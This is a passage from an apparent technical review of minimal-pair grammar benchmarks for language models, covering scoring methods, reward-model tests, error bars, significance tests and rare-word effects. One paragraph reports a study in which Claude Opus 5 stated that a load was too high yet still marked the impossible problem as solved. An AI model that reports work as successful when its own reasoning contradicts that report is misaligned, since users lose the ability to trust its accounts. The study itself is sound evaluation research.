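White and Arase tested ten open models with sentence probability, the frame and the yes/no question. They marked the yes/no question by comparing the scores for "Yes". They used three new versions of BLiMP, with common, rare and very rare words. The table gives the average accuracy over all three versions for eight of the models.

| Model | Sentence probability | Frame | Yes/no question |
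|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B, base | 77.3% | 78.8% | 52.9% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 78.1% | 80.7% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 75.3% | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 76.4% | 81.1% | 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, base | 76.6% | 79.5% | 85.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, instruction-tuned | 75.2% | 78.0% | 87.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B, base | 77.4% | 80.0% | 81.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B, instruction-tuned | 58.9% | 66.2% | 88.3% |

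The instruction-tuned Gemma-4-31B ranks last of the ten models by sentence probability, 16 points behind the next worst, but first on the yes/no question. The small base model Gemma-4-E4B ranks fourth by sentence probability but scores close to chance on the yes/no question. The two methods therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which of these two models learned more grammar.

In White and Arase's results, instruction tuning raised Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy by sentence probability by 1.1 points and lowered Qwen2.5-72B's by only 1.4, although they write that it consistently lowers this accuracy. In Ide and colleagues' results on BLiMP, three instruction-tuned models lost between 0.2 and 2.5 points. Gemma's loss of 18.5 points is the exception. White and Arase suggest that the probability a tuned model gives a bare sentence may partly reflect a preference for dialogue format. Gemma's tuning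 may have changed the probabilities of text outside that format more than the other models' tuning did. A tester can detect such a case by also scoring the base version, if the developer has released it.

Tuning doesn't always help a model answer questions either. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.7% on the yes/no question, while the base version scored 81.7%.

Which method scores higher also depends on the type of contrast and the language. On pairs with common words that test whether a verb can appear without its object, six base models averaged 66.6% by sentence probability and 87.0% by the yes/no question. On pairs that test clauses with a missing subject, they averaged 95.7% by sentence probability and 75.5% by the yes/no question. In Ide and colleagues' experiments, the yes/no question beat sentence probability for five of six models in English, but for only one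 of six in Chinese.

Neither method shows everything a model has learned. If the pairs contain no artefacts, a high score on either method is evidence that the model has learned something that separates the variants. A low score on one method is much weaker evidence that it has not, because the model may score well on the other. Failures under every method are more informative. Ide and colleagues found that models did poorly on pairs in which the corrupted variant has the same words in a different order, such as "What did Rose hate reports and James find?" Averaged across the models and the two best methods, accuracy was 71.6% on these pairs and 87.9% on the others. The gap was smaller for people, who scored 83.1% on these pairs and 89.7% on the others.

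For a base model with public weights, sentence probability is a good first choice, with the frame as a second measure. For an instruction-tuned model, reports should also include the yes/no question. Ide and colleagues recommend combining the frame and the yes/no question by majority vote over several wordings, which raised the Qwen2 base model to 90.2% on BLiMP. That is 1.6 points above the 88.6% scored by individual speakers but below the 96.4% scored by the majority verdict of twenty people. Ide and colleagues mistakenly describe 88.6% as the majority score.

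### Models as judges

Developers also use language models to grade the answers of other models. Similarly, a reward model scores answers during training and should give higher scores to those people prefer. Researchers test both by checking whether they rate a sound answer above a worse one. The scores are ratings of quality, so passing doesn't depend on how likely a model was to write the answer.

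ACES, a test set from 2022, does this for translation metrics, programs that rate a translation by comparing it with the source sentence, a human translation or both. It pairs correct translations with incorrect ones and covers 68 kinds of error, from changed characters to mistakes that require knowledge of the world to recognize. Based on the results, its designers recommended metrics that rely more on the source sentence and less on word overlap with the human translation.

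RewardBench (2024) applies the same idea to reward models, with one better and one worse answer to each prompt. RewardBench 2 (2025) mostly uses one good answer and three worse ones, and models scored about 20 points lower on it on average than on the original. The format may account for much of that drop. If a reward model rates the good answer above any single worse answer 90% of the time, and its errors are independent, it rates the good answer above all three 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the time.

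A judge that sees both answers can prefer the one shown first, so the tester should again ask in both orders. A reward model that rates each answer separately can't have this bias. Length and style can also reveal which answer is better, as they did in HaluEval.

The form of the question matters for current models too. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, gave twelve models engineering problems, some physically impossible, such as a beam carrying more than its collapse load. Asked for a full set of results, Claude Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beams, although it calculated the limit precisely enough in all ten separate questions. Some of its replies stated that the load was too high and still marked the problem as solved. When Yang and Wang asked only whether the load or speed could be reached, Opus 5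 rejected all 40 new impossible designs and none of the 40 possible ones. The experiment did not test judges, but it suggests that a judge should be asked separately whether an answer contains an error, before or instead of writing a full assessment.

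## Rare phenomena, averages and sample size

A model can score well overall on a test set and still fail on a rare phenomenon. Rarity causes this in three ways, and each needs its own remedy. A construction may occur so seldom in found text that the tester has only a few pairs for it. It may have enough pairs to measure but make up so little of the set that failures on it barely change the average. Or the construction may be common while the words in it are rare in the model's training text.

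### The uncertainty of a small sample

LingEval97 has 586 pairs in which the corrupted variant drops the German prefix "un-", for example by changing "unsicher" (uncertain) to "sicher" (certain). Sennrich could make these pairs only where a translator had used a word with that prefix. Many more sentences allow "un-" to be added, and that gave 11,244 pairs. The word-piece system ranked 86.5% of the 586 pairs correctly, but it would have scored a little higher or lower on 586 other sentences from the same kind of news.

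The standard error estimates how much such scores vary from sample to sample. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items of a test as a random draw from a much larger population of possible items. For an accuracy $a$ on $n$ items, the standard error is then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

The accuracy on the whole population lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score about 95% of the time. For the 586 pairs, the standard error is 1.4 points and the range is ±2.8 points. For noun phrase agreement, where the same system scored 95.6% on 21,813 pairs, the range is ±0.3 points.

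The formula is unreliable for very small samples and for scores near 100%. A model that passes all six Indonesian pairs that Güven and colleagues found would have a standard error of zero, despite the small sample. The Wilson interval, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* uses, still reflects the uncertainty in such cases. For a perfect score on $n$ pairs, its lower end is $n/(n + 3.84)$, which is 61% for six pairs and 94% for sixty.

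Both calculations assume that the items are independent, and in contrastive sets they often aren't. LingEval97 has several pairs from most sentences, so one odd translation can spoil them all. Miller recommends clustered standard errors. These add up the deviations from the average score within each cluster of related items before squaring them, so items that succeed or fail together raise the total:

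$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i}(s_{i,c}-\bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

Here $s_{i,c}$ is the score on item $i$ of cluster $c$, and $\bar{s}$ is the average score. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On another reading test, it was only 10% larger than the ordinary one.

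The Ukrainian set shows how much this can matter for a small category. Its 184 pairs on calques, which are expressions copied from Russian, use 46 expressions in four contexts each. Gemma-3-4B scored 77.2% on them. If the 184 pairs were independent, the margin of error would be ±6.1 points. If the model always passed or failed an expression in all four contexts, there would be only 46 independent observations, and the margin would be ±12.1 points. The actual margin is somewhere in between and could be calculated from the raw scores, which are public.

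Running a probability comparison again gives the same result, so only more items reduce the uncertainty. If the model reasons before answering, its answers vary, so repeating each question also helps. In one of Miller's examples, a comparison of two models on 198 questions can reliably detect differences as small as 13.2 points with one answer per question and 7.5 points with ten. Repeating questions takes a lot of computation for a set of thousands of pairs, but it makes sense for a phenomenon with two hundred.

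### Comparing two models on the same pairs

When two models take the same test, a pair that both pass or both fail says nothing about which model is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the pairs on which they differ. Let $b$ be the number that only the first model passes and $c$ the number that only the second passes. If the models were equally good, $b$ and $c$ should be about equal, and the test measures how far apart they are:

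$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

The Ukrainian study compared Gemma-3-12B with Lapa, a version trained further on Ukrainian text. Lapa passed 164 pairs that Gemma failed and failed 37 that Gemma passed. McNemar's test, with continuity correction, gives (164 − 37 − 1)²/(164 + 37) = 79, far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The difference of 8.8 points in overall accuracy is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance.

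With few differing pairs, an exact version of the test is safer. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which evaluates a Yiddish language model, uses it to compare two models. If the models are equally good, each differing pair is equally likely to favor either one, and the test computes the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one between $b$ and $c$.

In a small category, a few pairs can change the result of the exact test. MamayLM, another model adapted to Ukrainian, scored 10 points lower than its starting model on 60 pairs that test which case a verb requires, a net loss of six pairs. The Ukrainian study attributes this to chance, partly because Lapa showed no such drop. If MamayLM lost eight pairs and gained two, the exact test gives a probability of 0.11, which is too high to indicate a real loss. If it lost six and gained none, the probability is 0.03. Accuracies alone don't show these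 counts, so a report should also give $b$ and $c$. Even 0.03 would be weak evidence here, because the study includes twelve such comparisons, six phenomena for each of two adapted models.

If the counts are missing, a reader can still compare two published accuracies by combining their standard errors:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

Sennrich's two character-based systems scored 78.8% and 80.5% on the "un-" deletions, and the word-piece system scored 86.5%. Its leads of 7.7 and 6.0 points are larger than their ranges of about ±4.3 and ±4.2. The 1.7-point gap between the character-based systems is well inside its range of ±4.6, so 586 pairs are too few to rank those two. These ranges treat the systems' scores as unrelated, which usually overstates the uncertainty because models tend to fail the same hard items. Miller shows that the paired standard error shrinks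 as the two models' scores become more correlated. For two models that each score 86.5% on the 586 pairs, the range of the difference is ±3.9 if their scores are unrelated and ±2.8 if the correlation is 0.5.

#### Deciding the size in advance

A tester can work out before running anything how large a difference the set could detect. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning that the test would find a real difference of that size four times out of five. *PolyRoute* (2026), a benchmark of routing decisions in twelve languages, gives an approximation for paired comparisons. If two models differ on a share $d$ of $n$ items, the smallest detectable difference at the 1% significance level is about

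$$3.42\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

At the 5% level, the factor is 2.80. If two models differ on 12% of the pairs, the smallest detectable gap at this level is 12.5 points with 60 pairs, 4.0 points with 586 and 0.7 points with 21,813. *PolyRoute* has about 26 items per language. If two models differed on a quarter of them, the smallest detectable gap at the 1% level would be 34 points, so *PolyRoute* doesn't rank systems within a language. Using different assumptions, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point difference at the 5% level takes about 1,000 questions.

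Small tests also exaggerate differences between models. Card, Henderson and colleagues explain in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) that if only a large observed gap can reach significance, the gaps that do reach it will on average be larger than the real ones. One language test they examined has 147 items and could reliably detect only differences of at least 5.3 points, but the improvements researchers had claimed on it averaged 1.7 points.

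The risk of false positives grows with the number of phenomena tested. Comparing two equally good models on each of BLiMP's 67 types of contrast should produce about three "significant" differences at the 5% level. The simplest correction is to divide the significance level by the number of comparisons. In *PolyRoute*, 55 of 78 pairs of systems differed significantly at the 1% level, and 48 still did after this correction.

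### What an average leaves out

A report that gives only an overall score hides results on rare phenomena, even if they were measured accurately. The main results table for LingEval97 covers 89,661 pairs, of which 586 are "un-" deletions. If a system's accuracy on those 586 fell by 10 points, it would fail about 59 more pairs, and its overall score would fall by 0.07 points. Readers would probably miss a change that small, although the system would be accepting many more translations that say the opposite of the source.

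The negation results show that pooling can also change which system looks best.

| Edit | Pairs | Writes word pieces | Reads word pieces, writes characters | Reads and writes characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add "nicht" (not) | 1,297 | 94.8% | 92.7% | 92.1% |
| Replace "ein" (a) with "kein" (no) | 10,219 | 99.1% | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Add "un-" | 11,244 | 97.1% | 98.7% | 98.8% |
| Remove "nicht" | 2,919 | 93.0% | 91.0% | 91.5% |
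| Replace "kein" with "ein" | 538 | 88.7% | 85.1% | 86.4% |
| Remove "un-" | 586 | 86.5% | 78.8% | 80.5% |

Over all 26,803 negation pairs, the three systems score about 96.9%, 97.0% and 97.1%. The system that outputs word pieces has the lowest pooled score, although it scores highest on five of the six edits. The pooled score depends mostly on added negations, which make up 85% of the pairs, and among those on adding "un-", the only edit on which the character-based systems lead. Sennrich reported additions and deletions separately and identified deleted negation as the hardest error for these systems. The winner of the 2016 competition also scored lowest on deleted negation, with 88.4% on deleting "un-".

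Giving every phenomenon equal weight reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a tester averages the six categories in Sennrich's table equally, with deleted negation as one of them, a 10-point fall on "un-" deletions lowers the overall score by about 0.24 points instead of 0.07. Equal weights also make the overall score less certain, because small categories with wide uncertainty ranges then count as much as large ones.

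Equal numbers of pairs don't guarantee an informative average either. *TatBLiMP* (2026), a set of minimal pairs for Tatar, has a similar number of pairs for each phenomenon, but models trained specifically on Tatar score close to 100% on most phenomena. The average therefore consists mainly of pairs that these models rarely miss, and they differ on a few constructions such as relative clauses. Its designers considered giving more weight to the phenomena that separate models best, but kept plain accuracy with a breakdown by phenomenon because the weights would fit only current models. This seems the right choice, since such weights would also make next year's scores hard to compare with this year's.

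Scores for each phenomenon can reveal failures that don't show up in an overall average. Ukrainian has a special form for addressing someone, so a speaker calling Oleh says "Olezhe". The Ukrainian set has 300 pairs that contrast this form with the ordinary name. Across 19 models, average accuracy was 95.1% on subject-verb agreement but 15.3% on forms of address, where the models usually chose the wrong form. Gemma-2-2B scored 5% on forms of address but 74% overall, an overall score that would suggest a mediocre model with no particular weakness.

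The failure is partly due to length, because the correct form of address is about half a token longer on average. Scoring by the mean per token raised the average to 32.3%, still far below chance. Another likely cause is that people often use the ordinary name in the informal writing that models train on.

An average can also hide differences within a single phenomenon. The 19 models averaged 77.3% on calques, but the median expression scored 88.8%, and seven of the 46 expressions scored below 50%. On those seven, the models preferred the form that most Ukrainians use, although the reference works reject it. A developer who wants to fix the problem needs the list of those seven expressions more than the average.

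### Balanced and natural proportions

ContraPro gives the German pronouns "es", "sie" and "er" equal weight, so a system's score on it can differ widely from its score on ordinary text. Müller and colleagues tested a baseline that translates one sentence at a time. Their best system also read the previous sentence in both languages. Both were small recurrent networks from 2018, but equal weighting can have this effect on any model's score.

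| System | "es" | "sie" | "er" | Balanced average | Weighted by training frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence at a time | 85% | 31% | 17% | 44% | 67% |
| With the previous sentence | 87% | 48% | 45% | 60% | 75% |
| Always prefers "es" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 70% |

The last column uses the proportions in the systems' training data, where "es" accounts for about 70% of the three pronouns, "sie" for 18% and "er" for 12%. For the baseline, this gives

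$$0.70 \times 85 + 0.18 \times 31 + 0.12 \times 17 \approx 67\%$$

The balanced 44% measures how well the system tells the three pronouns apart when all are equally likely. This is the better figure for deciding whether a system uses context, and it rises by 16 points when the system reads the previous sentence. The 67% estimates how often the system would rank the right pronoun first in text with the same mix of pronouns as its training data. It rises by only 8 points with context, because most of the improvement is on the two rarer pronouns.

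The weighted figure also shows that the baseline does worse than a system that always prefers "es". The baseline loses 15% of the "es" items by preferring another pronoun, and it doesn't gain enough on the other items to make up for it. A developer can see from the 17% on "er" that the system needs work there. With 4,000 items, the range on that figure is only ±1.2 points.

The weighted figure is rough because the training data was not film subtitles and the counts include some uses of "it" that ContraPro leaves out. A tester who wants an estimate for a particular kind of text should count the pronouns in a sample of it.

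Unequal proportions of the pronouns also explain a difference in the breakdown by distance. The baseline scored 38% when the noun was one sentence back and 67% when it was more than three sentences back, although it has no access to the noun in either case. Müller and colleagues attribute this to the larger share of "es" among the farther items. Scoring each pronoun separately is difficult for those items, because only 50 of them have "sie" as the answer.

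The best system read only one previous sentence, but it still beat the baseline by 8 points when the noun was two sentences back, because the sentence in between often contains another pronoun for the same noun. In one example about a door, which is feminine in German, the previous sentence already refers to it as "sie".

### Rare words in ordinary constructions

A test can have thousands of pairs for every construction and still rely heavily on a few common words. In the original BLiMP, the 20 most frequent lemmas (words counted together with all their forms, such as "walk" and "walked") account for 14% of the nouns, verbs and adjectives. White and Arase created FreqBLiMP to find out whether models' grasp of grammar depends on this familiar vocabulary.

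#### How FreqBLiMP controls frequency

FreqBLiMP has 201,000 new pairs, 1,000 for each of BLiMP's 67 types of contrast in each of three word-frequency bands. The bands use the Zipf scale, on which 3 means about one occurrence per million words and each additional point means ten times as many. Common words have a value between 3.5 and 5.5, rare words between 2.4 and 3.2, and very rare words between 1.2 and 2.2. The rarest words allowed appear about once in 63 million words.

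Only nouns, verbs and adjectives change. BLiMP's vocabulary was too small, so White and Arase added words from public dictionaries and labelled each with the properties that the templates need, such as whether a noun refers to a living thing. For constructions that only certain verbs allow, they made lists by hand. A few of these lists did not have enough words in the rarer bands, so the program took the nearest available words. White and Arase treat the results for those constructions as descriptive.

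#### Small losses overall and large ones in places

Rare words made sentences much less probable but hardly changed accuracy. Log-probability fell by an average of 2.58 per word from the most to the least frequent words, or about 20 for an eight-word sentence.

| Base model | Common words | Rare words | Very rare words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 78.3% | 77.2% | 76.4% | −1.9 |
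| Gemma-4-31B | 78.6% | 77.5% | 76.0% | −2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.7% | 75.1% | 73.9% | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.9% | 75.3% | 74.5% | −1.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.5% | 78.1% | 77.7% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.1% | 78.2% | 77.5% | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.3% | 76.9% | 75.7% | −1.6 |

With scoring by sentence probability, the changes from common to very rare words are small, as the account by Hu and colleagues predicts. The largest loss, 2.6 points, was in one of the larger models, so size alone didn't prevent it.

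On one passive construction, accuracy fell 14.1 points from common to very rare words, which these averages don't show. That figure covers the six models that White and Arase could also test with the yes/no question. (Over all seven, the fall was 14.7 points, from 80.4% to 65.8%.) The pairs test whether a model can tell which verbs can be made passive. With common words, it has to prefer "Andrea isn't avoided by Irene" to "Andrea isn't responded by Irene". With very rare words, it has to prefer sentences like "Splicers weren't readjusted" to "Splicers weren't flounced". To do this, it must have learned that "readjust" can take an object and "flounce" can't, though it has seen few examples of "flounce".

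By contrast, average accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose by 2.5 points with very rare words, since a verb's ending shows its number even if the verb is unfamiliar. Common words can also mislead a model. In "This lieutenant who had shoved most sergeants has", the familiar sequence "sergeants have" biases a model towards the wrong form, and rarer nouns weaken that bias.

White and Arase ruled out two simpler explanations for the overall decline. Very rare words split into more tokens, 14.0 per sentence compared with 9.7, but the decline remained among pairs of similar token length. Rare words also form combinations that models have probably never seen. A large corpus of American English lacked 9% of the word combinations extracted from BLiMP and 86% of those from the very rare band, but accuracy fell by only 3.7 points between the two sets.

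The scoring method affects which losses appear. On pairs that test whether a verb can drop its object, accuracy measured by sentence probability barely changed, from 66.6% to 65.0%, because it was already too low to fall much further. Accuracy measured by the yes/no question fell from 87.0% to 72.6%.

#### What people made of the rare pairs

It is unfair to mark a model down for failing a pair that speakers can't judge. White and Arase therefore had three native English speakers judge 720 pairs from 12 types of contrast. Models had done worse with rarer words in eight of these types, and their performance was stable in three. The speakers could choose either sentence or answer that they couldn't decide.

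| Contrasts | Words | People correct, if they decided | People undecided | Models, all pairs | Models, pairs that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining | Common | 97.7% | 15.6% | 90.0% | 92.6% |
| Declining | Rare | 91.5% | 21.4% | 84.5% | 88.3% |
| Declining | Very rare | 87.7% | 32.5% | 83.3% | 88.4% |
| Stable | Common | 98.4% | 7.4% | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| Stable | Very rare | 98.4% | 5.2% | 92.8% | 92.8% |

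The model columns show average results for nine models on the yes/no question. A pair counts as confirmed if at least two of the three speakers chose the intended sentence. Both people and models got worse on the declining contrasts. With very rare words, the speakers made a choice and got it right only about 59% of the time. In more than half of the undecided cases, they said they didn't know some of the words.

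Restricting the test to confirmed pairs reduced the models' decline from 6.7 points to 4.2. Ambiguous items therefore account for some of the decline, but probably not all of it. The exact share is uncertain, because each figure for the declining contrasts comes from at most 120 pairs. The filter also removes pairs that are sound but contain words the speakers didn't know, such as "opa" for a grandfather. A model may well know such a word, so a tester should record why people couldn't decide rather than simply drop the pair.

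#### Words that a model has seen once

White and Arase estimated word frequency from general text because the training data of the models they tested is not public. A word that is rare in general text can still appear many times in a large model's training data. Even the rarest words in FreqBLiMP would appear about 16,000 times in a trillion words of general text.

In *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) tested small language models on words that were rare in the models' own training data, which contained either 10 million or 100 million words. They counted how often each noun and verb occurred in that data and tested words that occurred anywhere from once to more than 512 times. For inflection and agreement, they also tested forms that never occurred, such as the plural of a noun that the model had seen only in the singular.

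The pairs come in sets of four sentences. Llama-3.1-405B, a much larger model, writes a sentence for each of two words of similar frequency, and a program swaps the words. In a simplified example, "The cat is sleeping on the mat" and "The boat is sailing on the sea" become "The boat is sleeping on the mat" and "The cat is sailing on the sea". Each word occurs once in a correct sentence and once in a corrupted one, so a model can't succeed by preferring the more common word.

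A filter then checks that the training text contains enough information to solve the item. The large model sees one training sentence with the rare word replaced by the invented word "blick" and must choose which of the two new sentences uses "blick" correctly. An item stays only if the large model answers correctly for both words and in both orders.

In this test, average accuracy was 20.8 points lower on the least frequent words than on the most frequent for models trained on 10 million words, and 16.3 points lower for those trained on 100 million. The gap was largest on tests of word meaning, at 31.9 and 29.1 points. On tests of agreement it was only 12.6 and 7.9, which fits White and Arase's finding that agreement depends less on knowing the particular word.

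Rare words also separated the models better. Among models trained on 100 million words, the gap between the best and worst on word meaning was 3.8 times as wide for the rarest words as for the most frequent. The exception was agreement in the smaller set, where the gap was slightly narrower for rare words. A test that uses only common words can therefore make two models look similar when one learns new words much better.

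The original BLiMP can't show this, because it has too few pairs with rare words. Algayres and colleagues sorted its 6,000 subject-verb agreement pairs by how often the words occur in the 100-million-word collection. The words occur at least 512 times in 4,483 pairs, and the rarer word occurs exactly once in only 20. An accuracy of 80% on 20 pairs has a 95% confidence interval of about ±18 points. The new set has hundreds of pairs or more in most groups, and its combined scores have standard errors below two points in every frequency band.

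### What to report for each phenomenon

An overall score is useful only with the weights behind it, and readers need the following for each phenomenon to judge or recompute it:

- the number of pairs, and how many different sentences, templates or target words they come from
- the accuracy with its 95% range, beside the chance level and the score that people reach on the same kind of pair
- separate figures for each direction of an edit, such as added and removed negation
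- for a comparison of two models, the number of pairs that only one of them passed, and the smallest difference that the test could have detected
- how frequent the altered words are, in the model's training text if that is available and otherwise in general text
- how often people couldn't decide, and why

For LingEval97, the entry for removing "un-" could list 586 pairs, chance accuracy of 50%, a human ceiling of 98.5% (for deleted negations in general), and accuracies of 86.5% (±2.8) for the word-piece system and 80.5% (±3.2) for the fully character-based system. If a phenomenon has only a dozen pairs, a percentage looks more precise than it is, so it is more useful to print the pairs and mark which ones each model passed.

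## Whether ranking predicts what a model writes

A model can rank the correct variant first and still make the error in its own writing, or rank the corrupted variant first and write a correct text. The tester chooses both texts in a contrastive pair, and the model might never write either. Sennrich acknowledged this gap between ranking and writing when he published LingEval97, and researchers have since tried to measure it.

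A model can also pass a pair and make the error in that very sentence. In the invented example from the opening section, a model passes because "sleep" is twenty times as probable as "sleeps" after "The cats". If the program that generates the text always takes the most probable token, the model never writes "sleeps" there. But many programs draw the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Such a program draws "sleeps" once for every 20 times it draws "sleep". When two variants differ in a single token and the margin is $m$, the wrong form's share of the draws is

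$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

The corrupted variant's share of the pair's total probability is 27% when the log-probability margin is 1 nat, 5% when it is 3 and 0.03% when it is 8. Contrastive accuracy counts all three equally as passes.

### The system's own translation

Sennrich published three subject-verb pairs that the fully character-based translation system got wrong, along with the system's own translation of each sentence. The cost in the table is the negative log-probability per character, so lower is better.

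| English sentence | Correct variant | Corrupted variant | Own translation | What the system wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A team has since played only in the Swedish league, "which is not the same level" | 0.149 | 0.137 | 0.090 | The same kind of error, a plural verb for the league |
| A comedy show "taught us serious lessons" | 0.276 | 0.262 | 0.129 | A sentence with no verb for "taught" |
| Robert Lewandowski "had the best opportunities in the first half" | 0.551 | 0.507 | 0.046 | A correct sentence |

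In the league example, the failed pair correctly predicts the system's error. In the comedy example, a person checking the system's output for agreement errors would have nothing to judge, because the verb is missing. Sennrich counts it as an advantage of contrastive pairs that other mistakes in the output can't hide the one under test.

The system failed the Lewandowski pair but used the correct verb in its own translation. The human translator put the object first, "Die besten Gelegenheiten in Hälfte eins hatte Robert Lewandowski", so a plural noun stands where German usually has the subject. The system ranked the plural verb "hatten" above the correct "hatte". Its own translation put Lewandowski first, as in the English sentence. If the scores use natural logarithms, the corrupted variant is about ten times as probable as the correct one, but the system's own translation is more than a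 trillion times as probable as either. The system would therefore almost never have to choose between the two verbs in the human translator's word order.

The failure can still matter, for example in interactive translation, where a person types the start of a sentence and the system may have to continue from an opening it would not have written.

### Errors that systems almost never make

To find out how often such false alarms occur, Vamvas and Sennrich tested translation systems for two errors that are rare in training data. One is replacing a noun with "Ding" (thing), as Germans do in casual speech when they can't think of a word. The other is using the genitive after a preposition that requires the dative, such as "seit des Tags" instead of "seit dem Tag" (since the day), which some people do because the genitive sounds more educated. Vamvas and Sennrich found both errors very rare in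 machine translations too, whatever the quality of the system, so a test that predicts what systems write should give scores close to 100%.

For comparison, they also tested two errors that systems do make: dropping the negative prefix "un-" and leaving out a clause.

They trained large English–German models with 270 million parameters and then distilled each into a small one with 51 million, which learned from the large model's translations instead of human ones. The small models' BLEU scores were only slightly lower, at 35.7 against 37.3. Each figure below is an average over three models trained from different random starting points.

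| Error | Source of the pairs | Large models | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ding" for a noun | Human translations | 99.1% | 94.7% |
| | Machine translations | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| False genitive | Human translations | 95.4% | 91.2% |
| | Machine translations | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Dropped "un-" | Human translations | 94.0% | 78.3% |
| | Machine translations | 96.7% | 93.9% |
| Omitted clause | Human translations | 75.5% | 71.3% |
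| | Machine translations | 87.7% | 86.3% |

The distilled models seem to prefer a false genitive in about one in eleven pairs from human translations, but in only one in 250 pairs from machine translations. Their gap to the large models on "un-" also shrinks, from almost 16 points on pairs from human translations to less than 3 on pairs from machine translations.

#### Distributional discrepancy

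Vamvas and Sennrich attribute the false alarms to the distance between the test sentences and the text that a model would produce itself. They call this distance the distributional discrepancy. For each item, they take the score of the model's own translation $\hat{y}_i$ and subtract the score of whichever variant the model prefers, then average over all $n$ items:

$$\text{discrepancy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\text{score}(\hat{y}_i) - \max\big(\text{score}(c_i),\ \text{score}(w_i)\big)\Big]$$

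The score is the average log-probability per token, given the source sentence. On the false genitives from human translations, the discrepancy was 1.3 for the large models and 2.7 for the distilled ones, compared with 0.4 and 1.1 on those from machine translations. A discrepancy of 2.7 means a typical token in the model's own translation is about fifteen times as probable as one in the preferred variant.

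One item is a question about why Judah lost its land and temple. The human translator used the preposition "mitsamt" (along with). The distilled model scored the correct variant −2.58 and the one with the false genitive −2.55, so it got the item wrong by 0.03. It found both variants much less likely than its own translation, which used "und" (and) and scored −0.11.

In another example, a committee votes on an appointment. The human translation has "Personalie", an unusual word for an appointment, and scored −3.61. The variant with "Ding" scored higher, at −2.34, perhaps partly because "Ding" is a much more common word. The correct variant from a commercial translation system matched the distilled model's own translation word for word and scored −0.09, well above the −1.25 of its variant with "Ding".

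The measure is useful for comparing two test sets on one model, but less so for comparing models on one test set, because the scale of scores and margins differs between models.

#### Pairs from machine translations

Vamvas and Sennrich released the pairs they made from machine translations as DistilLingEval, which covers eight kinds of error. They had four commercial systems each translate a quarter of the English sentences again, and then inserted the errors by rule as before. Because machine translations can be wrong, they kept only those that contained the same relevant word as the human translation, such as the same "un-" adjective.

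This left 635 pairs for the false genitive, compared with 3,404 from human translations, and 6,701 for subject-verb agreement, compared with 31,978. Some items disappeared because the machine translation avoided the construction, as in the Judah example.

The remaining items are probably easier, since machine translations may use a construction only where it is unambiguous. Vamvas and Sennrich accept this bias because they want the test to resemble what systems write. But the two sets then differ in difficulty as well as in discrepancy, so the accuracy gains don't measure the effect of discrepancy alone. A tester can separate the effects of difficulty and discrepancy by comparing scores only on source sentences that appear in both sets.

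Some passes on the new pairs are also nearly automatic. If the correct variant is identical to the best translation the system found, the system can fail only if its search missed a more probable sentence containing the error. The test can still detect a weakness because the correct variants come from other systems. If the system under test drops a "not" that the commercial system kept, its own translation differs from the correct variant, and it may well assign the corrupted one a higher probability.

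A stronger system, a combination of several models from 2019, scored between 99.8% and 100% on seven of the eight error types in DistilLingEval. It scored 87.1% on omitted clauses, which suggests that good systems of that time still left clauses out.

Vamvas and Sennrich recommend pairs made from machine-generated text for predicting what a model will write when nothing constrains it. They recommend human-written pairs for measuring robustness, or how well the model handles text to which it assigns low probability. They also advise checking conclusions about a model's abilities against evidence from more natural use. Machine-generated pairs are harder to make outside translation because there is no source sentence to translate again. For dialogue, Vamvas and Sennrich suggest translating human text into another language and back.

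### Weighing every likely verb

An agreement pair tests one verb, but a model writing freely can choose among thousands. Newman, Ang and colleagues (2021), in *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, therefore distinguish whether a model can conjugate any verb correctly from whether it correctly conjugates the verbs it is likely to write.

In their toy example, a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" and only two verbs exist. The model prefers "are" to "is", which is right, and "exists" to "exist", which is wrong. The two correct forms together have 70% of the probability. A test that uses only "be" gives the model 100%, and a test that counts both verbs equally gives it 50%. But if a program draws a verb at random from the model's probabilities, the verb is correct 70% of the time. For a context $x$ and a list of verbs with correct forms $v_+$ and wrong forms $v_-$,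 this last figure is

$$\frac{\sum_{v} P(v_+ \mid x)}{\sum_{v} \big[P(v_+ \mid x) + P(v_- \mid x)\big]}$$

Newman and colleagues computed all three figures for four models from 2018 and 2019, using a list of 3,562 English verbs. For each model, they kept only the verbs whose two forms were each a single token.

| Test sentences for GPT-2 XL | Original test verbs | All verbs, equal weight | All verbs, weighted by probability |
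|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 100% | 86% | 90% |
| Subject and verb inside a reported statement | 89% | 65% | 96% |
| BLiMP agreement pairs | 91% | 75% | 82% |

The weighted figure is a share of probability and the others are pass rates, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, the original tests overestimated how well GPT-2 could conjugate verbs in general, and on reported statements the verbs it was likely to write were mostly correct. Scores fell by up to 40% on verbs to which models gave low probability. White and Arase later found a similar result for very rare verbs in passives.

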